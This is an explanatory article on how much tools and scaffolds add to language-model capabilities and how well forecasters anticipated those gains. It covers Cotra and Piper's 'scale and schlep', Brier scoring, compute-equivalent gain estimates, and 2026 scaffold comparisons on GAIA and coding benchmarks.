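# Forecasting capability gains from AI models with tools, and the record of past predictions

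## What tool-augmented models are and what counts as a surprise

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast body of writing to continue text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. On its own, a model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file, look up a web page or run a program. A tool-augmented model is a language model connected to software that can do those things, such as a search engine, a file editor or a code interpreter, which runs code and returns the result. Since at least 2023, people who follow AI have disagreed about how much tools add to what a model can do and whether forecasters anticipate the gains.

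### How a model writes, and where it slips

A model works on tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 runs. Each run does a limited amount of computation, so a calculation with many sequential steps may not fit into one. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right when they have to answer straight away, but even frontier models, the most capable of their time, fail at five-digit ones.

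Writing out intermediate steps, which researchers call chain of thought, helps a good deal because each step becomes part of the text for the next run. But models still make arithmetic errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of numbers to add, up to 100 digits long, and every model without a code tool became less accurate as the numbers got longer. Many of the errors were mistakes in carrying, which seemed to occur independently. If a model has probability *p* of getting each difficult carry wrong and a sum contains *n* of them, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and 20 such carries, that is about 82%. Ordinary software adds the same numbers correctly every time.

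### One trip round the agent loop

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The program that makes this possible, called a scaffold or harness, prompts the model, carries out its tool calls, keeps the record and determines when to stop.

In a task from *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025), the model must count the customers in a data file of about 75 lines, calculate their average age to full decimal precision, and save the answer in a new file. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short structured request to run a piece of software. Here the first output is a call to read the file. The scaffold opens the file, adds its contents to the end of the prompt, and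 runs the model again.

This time the output is a few lines of Python that load the file, count the rows and average the ages. The scaffold runs the code and appends the result. If the code crashes, it appends the error message, and the model can correct the program in its next output. Another call saves the figures. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. Scaffolds usually also have a hard limit; Roig's allowed 20 rounds.

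Commercial products use the same sequence. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's coding agent, where one request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. Each call lengthens the prompt, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), so the scaffold must also replace older material with a shorter version when space runs low. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model's outputs determine the next step, and uses "workflow" for systems in which a developer has fixed the order of steps in code.

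DeepSeek V3.1 solved the customer task in all 30 runs Roig examined, each time by running Python. Granite 4 Small, a much smaller IBM model with the same tools, read the file, wrote down totals without calculating them, and failed all 30.

That comparison changes both the model and the method, so it doesn't show how much Python helped. Granite's results on a related task are better evidence. It succeeded in 2 of 30 runs, both times using Python, and in one failed run it guessed 305,460 when the correct figure was about 920,968. But in some of the other failures Granite did use Python, wrote faulty code and never fixed it, so having the tool was of little use.

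A cleaner comparison tests the same model with and without a tool. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers far more accurately with code execution than without it, and that its remaining errors came from runs in which it skipped the tool or miscopied the tool's answer. Earlier, *PAL* (2022) tested a model on school maths problems containing very large numbers. Accuracy rose from 20.1% with written reasoning to 61.5% when the model wrote a program instead. *PAL* also compared the written reasoning in 25 cases with the reasoning for the same problems with ordinary numbers. It was nearly identical in 16 of them, which suggests that the model had failed at the arithmetic.

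Using code can also lower accuracy. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) compared direct answers with generated code on questions about structured data. With code, Mistral-large's accuracy rose from 46.0% to 65.4% on sums and other aggregates, but fell from 86.9% to 67.1% on extraction, where the answer only needs to be copied out.

Newer models still benefit from tools. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen et al., 2026) pasted financial spreadsheets into prompts as text, and the best model answered 82.4% of questions correctly. Average accuracy across all ten configurations, a few of them old, fell from 86.2% on the easiest file to 48.6% on the largest. *SleuthBench* (2026) tested models as recent as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and gave them a Python tool for the tables as standard, citing earlier evidence that models alone are unreliable even at looking up a cell.

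### Scale and schlep

Agents were much worse than this in October 2023, when Ajeya Cotra, a researcher and grantmaker, and the journalist Kelsey Piper published the essay "Scale, schlep, and systems" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. They divided progress in language models into two sources. Scale means training larger models on more data with more computing power, and training them more efficiently. Schlep (from the Yiddish for hauling something heavy) is the unglamorous work of turning a model into something people can use. It includes better prompts, built-in fact-checking, fine-tuning (further training on a small, well-chosen dataset), tools such as web search, and ordinary software engineering.

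Cotra and Piper thought scale had been by far the bigger factor up to then. But a language model is like an engine, which needs many other parts before it becomes a usable vehicle. They also thought the two sources would reinforce each other, and gave chain of thought as an example. It takes almost no resources, but it works only on models that are already large, and the largest gain most from it.

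The best-known agent at the time was Auto-GPT, which took a goal from the user and then repeatedly prompted itself to act on it. Cotra and Piper wrote that it was "not very good". Users complained that it kept finding reasons to do more research and never started the task. But well-funded companies were working on these faults, and Cotra and Piper said it would not be surprising if schlep alone made systems built on GPT-4-level models much more useful in five years.

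That takes the claim to October 2028. The claim is mild and hard to test. Few companies will spend years refining the software around a GPT-4-level model when much better models are on sale, so a shortage of impressive products built on GPT-4 would prove little. Running an old model in new software is a more informative test.

"Useful" is ambiguous here too. One of the essay's examples is ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. InstructGPT, built on basically the same technology, had attracted mostly researchers. Cotra and Piper attribute the difference to presentation, user experience and marketing. These are all schlep, and they increased the number of people using language models without changing much about what the models could do.

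Cotra made the prediction about observers in a companion essay on Planned Obsolescence, also from 2023, where she wrote that "many experts will soon be surprised yet again". Her main reason was that she thought experts and professional forecasters were badly underestimating how much companies would spend on training. Her forecast could therefore come true even if tools added nothing.

### Three questions that get tangled

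Researchers can measure how much tools add to a model by keeping the model fixed and varying the software around it (the harness), or by statistically comparing many pairings of model and harness. *How good is your harness?* takes the second approach for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical computing tasks, and finds that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model. Other researchers convert such gains into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect, called the "compute-equivalent gain".

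The rate at which whole systems improve is different, because the model, the tools and the money spent on each run all change together. Most headline scores for agents measure whole systems. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

Whether observers expected the improvement is also a separate question. A large gain from tools is no surprise if everybody foresaw it, and real progress can fall short of a bold forecast. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* calls this progress surprisingly slow.

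An exchange about a mathematics test shows how the questions get mixed up. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reviewed his year-old predictions about MATH, a set of contest problems. The best score by the deadline, 30 June 2023, was 69.6%. A reader pointed out that GPT-4 with a code interpreter had since reached 84.3%. Another replied that the test assumed no calculator, because a short script can solve many contest problems by trying a thousand options. He conceded that the forecasting site might not have stated that rule.

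The 84.3% score is evidence about the effect of tools, but it doesn't measure that effect cleanly, because the 69.6% score came from a specially fine-tuned GPT-4 and the two systems therefore differed in more than the interpreter. The 84.3% score can't be used to judge Steinhardt's forecast. It came after his deadline, and it wouldn't have counted anyway if the forecasting question ruled out calculators.

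### Three meanings of surprise

In the strictest sense, an outcome surprises a forecaster if it falls outside an interval they stated beforehand. For example, Cotra, again on Planned Obsolescence, forecast the longest time horizon that would be reported as of the end of 2026. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time on tests run by the evaluation group METR. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile 15 hours and her 80th about 40, so she put 60% of her probability between 15 and about 40 hours.

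A result of 12 hours would fall outside that range, but Cotra had given a 40% chance to a result outside it, so this one shouldn't count as a shock. Readers need to know how likely the forecaster thought a miss was before they can interpret one, and a 90% or 95% interval is a better test of surprise. Cotra also warned that METR's tests might be unable to measure a horizon near the top of her range, which would leave the outcome in doubt.

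Surprise can also mean a break from an earlier trend. Identifying a break takes a series of measurements and a rule for extending it, but no forecaster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which makes the step from one hour to two as large as the step from eight to sixteen. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line, and a break appears as a change in slope. A break may not surprise forecasters, if they predicted the acceleration. They can also be surprised without a break, if they expected progress to stall and the trend continues.

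Some expressions of surprise have no recorded forecast behind them. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that the progress had caught him completely off guard, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee that he and many others had been surprised by systems like ChatGPT. Cotra cited both as anecdotes in the companion essay. Such statements are sincere and come from people who know the field, but nobody can check them against a number, and people remember their past expectations badly. Informal impressions of what others expected can also differ from recorded forecasts. In 2022 Steinhardt thought experts had underestimated progress even more than the hired forecasters in his contest had. A year later, when he had formal predictions to compare, the experts had done better than the forecasters. He suspected that selection and effort explained much of the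 change, since his earlier impression of the experts came from hallway conversations.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

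In her forecasts for 2026, for example, Cotra gave about an 80% chance that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for some 20 guests by the end of the year, and a 10% chance that AI research at the leading company would be almost fully automated. Suppose only the first of these happens.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday party | 0.8 | 1 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
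| Automated AI research | 0.1 | 0 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.025 |

If both went the other way, the scores would be 0.64 and 0.81, for an average of 0.725. Squaring makes confident errors count heavily, and it also means forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. For an event whose true probability is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% can expect a score of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for one who says 100% and 0.25 for one who says 50%.

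When a forecaster gives a probability distribution for a quantity such as a test score, the natural check is the outcome's percentile in that distribution. In July 2022 Steinhardt published a distribution for the best score a year ahead on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The result was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile, meaning he had given a 66% chance to a score that low or lower. On MATH the result was at his 41st percentile. Both results were near the middle of what he expected. A result at the 99th percentile would have been a surprise in the strict sense.

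If a forecaster's distributions are sound, the outcomes of many forecasts will be spread evenly across the percentiles, with about a tenth below the 10th and a tenth above the 90th. Too many outcomes near the top mean the forecaster keeps underestimating, while too many at both ends mean the intervals are too narrow, which Steinhardt considers the usual beginner's mistake.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so about 80% of the events given an 80% chance should happen. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so one outcome can't establish or refute it. When an 80% forecast fails, the forecaster may have been overconfident, or it may have been one of the 20% of such forecasts that should fail. Cotra listed five tasks, gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each by the end of 2026, and said that she expected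 to get four right. If the five were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get all five about 33% of the time, four about 41%, and three or fewer about 26%, so even three out of five would be only weak evidence that she was poorly calibrated.

A miss far out in the tail is stronger evidence against a forecast, though a single miss proves it wrong only if the forecast gave that outcome a 0% chance. If the forecasts are sound, an outcome has a 5% chance of landing above the 95th percentile, and two independent outcomes have a 1 in 400 chance of both doing so. But AI benchmarks are rarely independent, because one strong new model can raise scores on many of them at once. Steinhardt cautioned that his own good results rested on a sample of two, and the effective sample may be even smaller, since both came from GPT-4.

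## Measuring tool gains as extra training compute

Points are easier to gain on some tests than on others, so a browser that adds 10 points on a quiz and a calculator that adds 10 points on a maths exam may not be equally big improvements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) proposed comparing improvements in units of training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Training compute can serve this purpose because more of it tends to raise scores on most tests. A tool with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on a test raises the score as much as training the model with five times the compute would have.

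Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to five types of post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its main training. Tool use connects the model to other software. Prompting changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding solved examples. Scaffolding organises the model's steps or passes information between copies of it. Solution selection picks one of many answers the model produces. Data generation supplies more or better data for fine-tuning.

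### How the estimate works

Suppose a model is trained as efficiently as possible with compute *C* and then given an enhancement. The gain from the enhancement is *C′*/*C*, where *C′* is the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score.

*C′* is hard to find because nobody will train a huge model just to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimated it from other researchers' published results, without running experiments. Where a small model with the enhancement beat a larger model without it, they divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. This ratio is a lower bound on the gain, because the small model scored higher than the large one. For some other cases, they fitted a line to the scores of plain models of different sizes and read off the compute at which the line reached the enhanced model's score.

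Suppose a score rises by *b* points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and a tool adds *d* points. Going from *C* to *C′* adds *b* × log₁₀(*C′*/*C*) points to the plain model's score. Setting this equal to *d* gives

*C′*/*C* = 10^(*d*/*b*)

With *b* = 8 and *d* = 6, the gain is 10^0.75, or about 5.6. The table keeps the tool's contribution at 6 points and varies only how much the score improves with more compute.

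| Points per tenfold increase in compute (*b*) | Points the tool adds (*d*) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 32 |
| 2 | 6 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 6 | 1,000,000 |

The tool is equally helpful in every row. A gain of 1,000 could mean that a tool is very helpful, or that extra compute barely improves scores on that test. Because *b* is in the exponent, modest errors in it change the gain a lot. If the true slope could be anywhere from 5 to 11 points, the gain in the first example could be from 3.5 to 16.

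A straight line also fails near the top of a test. From 92%, a slope of 8 points predicts a score of 100% after one tenfold increase in compute and 108% after two. An S-shaped curve is more sensible. On one such curve, each tenfold increase adds 0.32 to the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which is about 8 points when the score is near 50%. A tool that raises the score from 47% to 53% still has a gain of about 5.6 on this curve, but one that raises it from 92% to 98%, also 6 points, has a gain of about 34,000. If the second tool raised the score only to 97%, its gain would be about 1,700, so a single answer on a 100-question test changes the estimate twentyfold.

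Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem with Minerva, a model that Google fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers. Its smallest version, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), beat a plain 540-billion-parameter model on the MATH contest problems, which puts the gain at more than 67 times. The fitted line put it at 1,700 times, or 1,200,000 times with majority voting, where the model answers many times and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these figures were implausibly high and suspected that a straight line was the wrong fit.

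### What the 2023 estimates were

The clearest example for tools is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the original training compute. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. On general question answering, it beat a model trained with 7 times as much compute. The tools brought no significant improvement on translation, so the gain there is about 1x, equivalent to little or no extra training compute. Toolformer and GPT-3 belong to different model families, however, so some of the difference may come from their design or training data.

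The estimated gain for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned to use a web browser from human demonstrations, is about 13. This is weaker evidence about tools than it looks, because it measures the value of more practice with a browser rather than the value of having one. It rests on the finding that eight times as many demonstrations helped more than going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. A separate comparison on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, gave a gain of more than 220, but there WebGPT also produced several answers and submitted the best.

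RETRO looks up similar passages in a database while it predicts text. The gain from this was 43 on one collection of text, 8 to 17 on another, and close to nothing on two more.

Estimates for the other four types were in the same broad range:

| Type | Technique | Test | Gain | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | over 26 | 5 to 50 times |
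| Prompting | Chain of thought | GSM8K (school maths) | about 9 | up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, a search through many attempts with feedback | HumanEval (short programs) | over 10 | about 80 times |
| Solution selection | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | GSM8K | over 26 | about 200 times |
| Data generation | The model writes programming puzzles and trains on solutions that pass a check | A coding benchmark | over 22 | unchanged |

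Epoch AI, which took part in the study, published a summary under the same title. Its headline claim was that some enhancements improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. It also gave 5 to 30 times as the typical range.

The 1% covers only the one-off compute needed to prepare the model. GPT-4's training compute cost roughly $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, which many more groups can afford. But this leaves out the running costs in the last column and all human labour. One technique in the survey used about 0.001% of training compute but needed people to label 800,000 steps of reasoning, which is over 1,000 hours of work even at five seconds a label. A few enhancements also took more than 1% to prepare. Minerva's fine-tuning, for example, took about 10% of the original compute. Running costs matter little to somebody who wants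 to demonstrate an ability once, but a great deal to a company answering millions of questions.

These figures are for models from 2020 to 2023, and several of the enhancements are now considered part of the model itself. Instruction-following training, for example, had a gain of over 3,900 when human raters compared answers, but it was already standard practice when the survey came out, so adding it to a current chatbot would not produce that gain again.

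### Why a gain may not carry over

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually test their own techniques where they expect them to do well, and are more likely to publish a comparison with bigger models if it is flattering. Their own procedure adds to this upward bias, because they used one paper per enhancement and generally kept the highest gain among the available pairs of models.

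Chain of thought is a good test of how much this matters, because the paper estimated its gain twice. The gain of 9 came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had seen too little training data for its size. A better-trained large model would have scored higher, so the comparison overstated the gain. A second estimate, using newer models and less mathematical tests, found gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. The formula failed on the eighth because the bigger model did worse than the smaller one. That made *b* negative, so an improvement came out as a "gain" of 0.05.

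I would put more weight on the second set, at least for the kind of question it covers.

 The newer models had fewer obvious flaws, and the seven tests that gave usable results weren't ones that the technique's inventors had picked.

The gain from a tool also depends on the size of the model. Suppose a model gains 8 points per tenfold increase in training compute without a tool and 10 points with it, and the tool currently adds 6 points. The model without the tool would need about 5.6 times the compute to catch up, but cutting the compute of the model with the tool by a factor of about 4 would erase its lead. The tool's "equivalent compute" could therefore be either 5.6 or 4. The two figures agree only when a tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points with and without the tool.

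Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a measured case in which the compute saved by a better model design grew with the size of the training run. Switching from an older type of network to a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in very small training runs and 26 in runs thirty times larger. A scaffold's advantage can instead shrink when the model improves. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), one coding scaffold's advantage over a minimal one fell from 13.60 points to 5.47 when a stronger Claude model replaced a weaker one.

 

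The measure doesn't work for tasks that a model without tools can't do at any size. No amount of training lets a model without internet access book a flight or read this morning's news. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for agents that played Minecraft or ran chemistry experiments through a robot, and suggested comparing agent designs with each other instead. So the survey leaves out some of the cases where tools matter most, and its typical range of 5 to 30 applies to tasks that a model without tools can do at least partly.

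The boundary is less clear for tasks that only require thinking. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves, under an assumption from complexity theory, that a scaffold running a search procedure can solve problems that a class of models limited to short reasoning cannot. In its experiments, though, larger models and longer chains of thought narrowed or closed the gap.

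### Forecasting the gains, and whether they multiply

With *b* = 8, two tools that each add 6 points have a gain of 5.6 each. Their combined gain is the product, about 32, only if they fix different mistakes and so add 12 points together. If both fix the same mistakes, the total stays at 6 points and the gain at 5.6. If half of the second tool's points are new, the total is 9 points and the gain is about 13. Davidson and colleagues suspected that overlap was common but had too little data to measure it.

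Lifland, Becker and Campos wrote *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* as part of their risk assessment work for the organisation SaferAI. They wanted to know how fast the abilities of an openly released or stolen model would grow as other people improved its tools and scaffolds, even though the model itself stayed the same.

They first listed enhancements by date and reduced each published gain to a guess for an "average task". They cut WebGPT's gain of about 20 on question answering to 8 because they judged that browsing helps with only some kinds of task. They cut RETRO's 43 to 2 because that result came from text very similar to text in the training collection.

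Within each type, they allowed for overlap by raising the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying. A power of 1 means no overlap and 0 means the new technique adds nothing. For tools the sum runs as follows:

- WebGPT starts the total at 8.
- RETRO, with a gain of 2 and a power of 0.2, raises it to 8 × 2^0.2, about 9.
- Toolformer, with a gain of 7 and a power of 0.3, raises it to 9 × 7^0.3, about 16.

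Simple multiplication would have given 112. The powers are guesses.

To combine the five types, they ranked the totals from largest to smallest, raised each to a smaller power than the last (1, then *M*, then *M*², and so on, with *M* set at 0.6), and multiplied the results. The final totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution selection, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The overall gain is roughly 45,000, to which tools contribute a factor of only 1.4. With *M* at 0.3 the gain is about 1,200, and with *M* at 0.8 it is about 2.4 million.

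The overall gain grew about tenfold a year. Growth ranged from about 4 times to 40 times a year across the values of *M* that Lifland and colleagues thought defensible. They asked readers not to take the figure too seriously, with good reason. Their table raises the data total from 30 to 134 at a technique with a power of zero, which should have changed nothing under their own rule. They also argue that no enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which limits the gain there to under 10,000. The formula's total for an average task already exceeds that limit.

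Their only direct evidence on overlap came from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from several places. The LATS scaffold improved results about as much as 400 times the training compute would, and a simpler scaffold, ReAct, about as much as 4 times. Together they matched about 1,850 times the compute, slightly more than the 1,600 times expected if their gains did not overlap. Lifland and colleagues had expected heavy overlap. All these figures are very uncertain because they rely on a slope drawn through just two models.

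By the end of the project, they concluded that compute-equivalent gain has serious flaws, especially over long periods, and tentatively recommended forecasting raw performance instead. They also wanted experiments that test combinations of enhancements on a single fixed model.

METR (2024) tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, security, research and question answering. With the same simple scaffold, the raw version of the model succeeded 5% of the time and OpenAI's June 2023 release succeeded 30% of the time. METR then added more tools, better prompts and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase from 30% wasn't statistically significant.

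OpenAI's own training raised the score by about 26 points, similar to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. If GPT-4 took ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5, as is commonly estimated, METR's extra 8 points were equivalent to roughly doubling the training compute, which is well below the typical range in the 2023 survey. This figure doesn't compare tools with no tools, however, because even the simplest scaffold could run code. METR also used a limited set of techniques and expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

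### Estimates since 2023

In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the same accounting to reasoning models, which developers train to work through long chains of thought before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate the compute a GPT model would need to match the score of o1, the first reasoning model, and divided it by the training compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the gain was equivalent to about 9 times as much training compute. Across several tests and models, their central estimate was about 10 times, with individual results from 1 to 100.

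Part of this gain comes from reasoning models writing much more before they answer, rather than from training. Ho and Berg separated the two effects using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which runs with or without extended thinking. They found that the effects were roughly equal, so a total gain of 10x would be the product of two gains of about 3.2x. The split depends on how long the model thinks and on their assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training.

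The gains were also uneven. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and the largest gains tended to come in subjects such as maths, where a computer can check the answer. Even so, reasoning training helped on a wider range of tests than many of the 2023 enhancements did.

Other researchers have used the same reasoning to compare computing used to answer questions with computing used for training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's charts for o1. On a maths contest, 100 times more computing per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord treated the second gain as half the first, so matching the 60-point rise would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Without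 that rounding, the figure is about 4,300. Epoch AI argues that the returns to this training may be higher than Ord's estimate implies.

The closest recent equivalent for scaffolds measures gains in money. *Just a Wrapper*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, compared the cost and accuracy of 18 models in different scaffolds and found that the best changes of scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. The price of a fixed level of performance has been falling about tenfold a year, so the paper equates such a change with two years of progress. That is a best case, measured against one particular general-purpose scaffold, and it can't be compared with the 2023 figure of 5 to 20 times because it measures the price of an answer rather than training compute. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others, so no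 single multiplier could describe its effect.

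## Comparing the same model in different software

In 2026 several groups ran frontier models on fixed sets of tasks and changed only the scaffold. The differences they found ranged from roughly zero to 28 percentage points.

### General assistant tasks

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, reported the largest difference. GAIA's questions call for web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning, and a program checks the short final answer. Starace took 53 questions from the easiest of GAIA's three levels and 86 from the middle one, and ran each question three times with every pairing of five models and three scaffolds:

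- The simple loop, a standard design called ReAct, has the model think and use tools in alternation until it gives an answer.
- The three-role scaffold uses the same model as a planner, an actor that works with the tools, and a rater that checks the answer and can send it back.
- The plan-first scaffold has the model write a complete plan without tools. A fresh prompt then gives the model the plan to carry out.

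The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the middle level, leaving out runs that a software defect cut short.

| Model | Simple loop | Three roles | Plan first | Largest gap | Gap between three roles and plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 1 |
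| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 4 |

Changing only the scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models. Opus trails Gemini by 14 points when both run in the simple loop but leads by nearly 9 in the three-role scaffold. The better scores didn't come from more tool calls or more text. Averaged across the models, the simple loop made 22 tool calls per attempt on these questions, compared with about 9 for the three-role scaffold and about 6 for the plan-first scaffold, and it also produced the most text. When a tool call failed partway through, the three-role scaffold still reached the right answer 57% of the time, compared with 38% for the simple loop.

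Starace registered several predictions before collecting the data. One was that at least one model's scores on the easiest level would differ by 10 points or more between scaffolds. Haiku's did, with 46% in its best scaffold and 23% in its worst. Another was that planning first would help most on questions that come with a file to read. It didn't, although this was tested on only 16 questions.

The prediction most relevant to future progress was that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, which would mean that the gains from scaffolding fade as models improve. This held within the Claude family on the easiest level, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the middle level, Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap of all.

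However, the scaffolds didn't have the same tools. Starace had planned to give all three the same set, but the simple loop kept the tools from its standard version. It had an interactive web browser instead of the search tool the other two had, and it had no text editor. Any comparison with the simple loop therefore mixes the effect of the structure with the effect of the tools.

The last column of the table avoids this problem because the three-role and plan-first scaffolds had identical tools. In that column, the gap within the Claude family shrinks from 26 points to 3 and then to 1 as the models get stronger, as Starace predicted. So the evidence against the prediction comes from comparisons in which the tools also changed. This doesn't show that the prediction was right, because both scaffolds plan before acting, and the small gap between them doesn't measure how much planning itself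 helps Opus. But the headline overstates the evidence that scaffolds will keep mattering for stronger models.

The defect also weakens the comparison. Partway through the study, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that the connecting software didn't recognise, which ended 43 of Opus's 258 attempts in the three-role scaffold on the middle level. The 28-point gap excludes those attempts, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The error occurred where the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the record, which is more likely in long runs. The lost attempts may therefore have been harder than average, and excluding them may make the scaffold look better than it is. The simple loop lost none of its Opus attempts this way, and the defect didn't affect Gemini or GPT-5.5.

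Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode, because its cost varied unpredictably between companies. That kept the comparison even, but people usually leave reasoning on for hard tasks. A model that already plans in its reasoning may gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan.

### Coding agents

Companies have put the most work into scaffolds for coding, so one might expect the biggest gains there. METR measures time horizons mostly with two general-purpose scaffolds of its own, and sceptics had often told it that commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex would do much better.

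In February 2026 METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several possible actions, other copies rate them, and only the highest-rated action is carried out. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

These percentages are the share of bootstrap samples in which one scaffold had the longer time horizon, not success rates. A bootstrap sample is a new set of results drawn at random from the original ones, with some tasks repeated and others left out. The analyst draws thousands of these samples and recalculates both time horizons for each. If one scaffold leads in nearly every sample, its lead probably doesn't depend on a few tasks where it happened to do well.

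A figure of 50.7% means that the two scaffolds led about equally often. A figure of 14.5% means that Triframe, METR's scaffold, led Codex in about 85% of the sets. That result leans towards Triframe but falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance, which requires one scaffold to lead in about 97.5% of the sets.

The percentages also don't measure how much the scaffolds differed in performance. An even split of the samples could mean that two scaffolds are equally good, or that the measurements are too noisy to separate them. METR concluded only that the commercial scaffolds made no huge difference for these two models. In earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it hadn't found major improvements either.

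Some of the failures help explain why. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted, though the test had no user. Opus in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, found that the result was poor, and submitted it anyway. People mostly use these products interactively and correct the agent as it works, so a test without a person may miss part of what the products add.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) also found small differences in success but large differences in cost. Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 technical tasks. Switching scaffolds changed a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most four tasks, and only the largest difference was statistically significant.

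The number of tokens used per solved task, however, differed by a factor of up to 40. At the same price per token, a solution that costs 25 cents in the most efficient scaffold would cost $10 in the least efficient. A test that reports only success rates would show these scaffolds as nearly equal, even though some might be too expensive for everyday use. The scaffolds also failed in characteristic ways, whichever model they ran. Runs in OpenCode, for example, tended to idle until time ran out.

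Both of those experiments compare finished products. Cotra and Piper's argument about schlep was that steady engineering around a model would keep making it more useful. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing that directly. It ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, with the same model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

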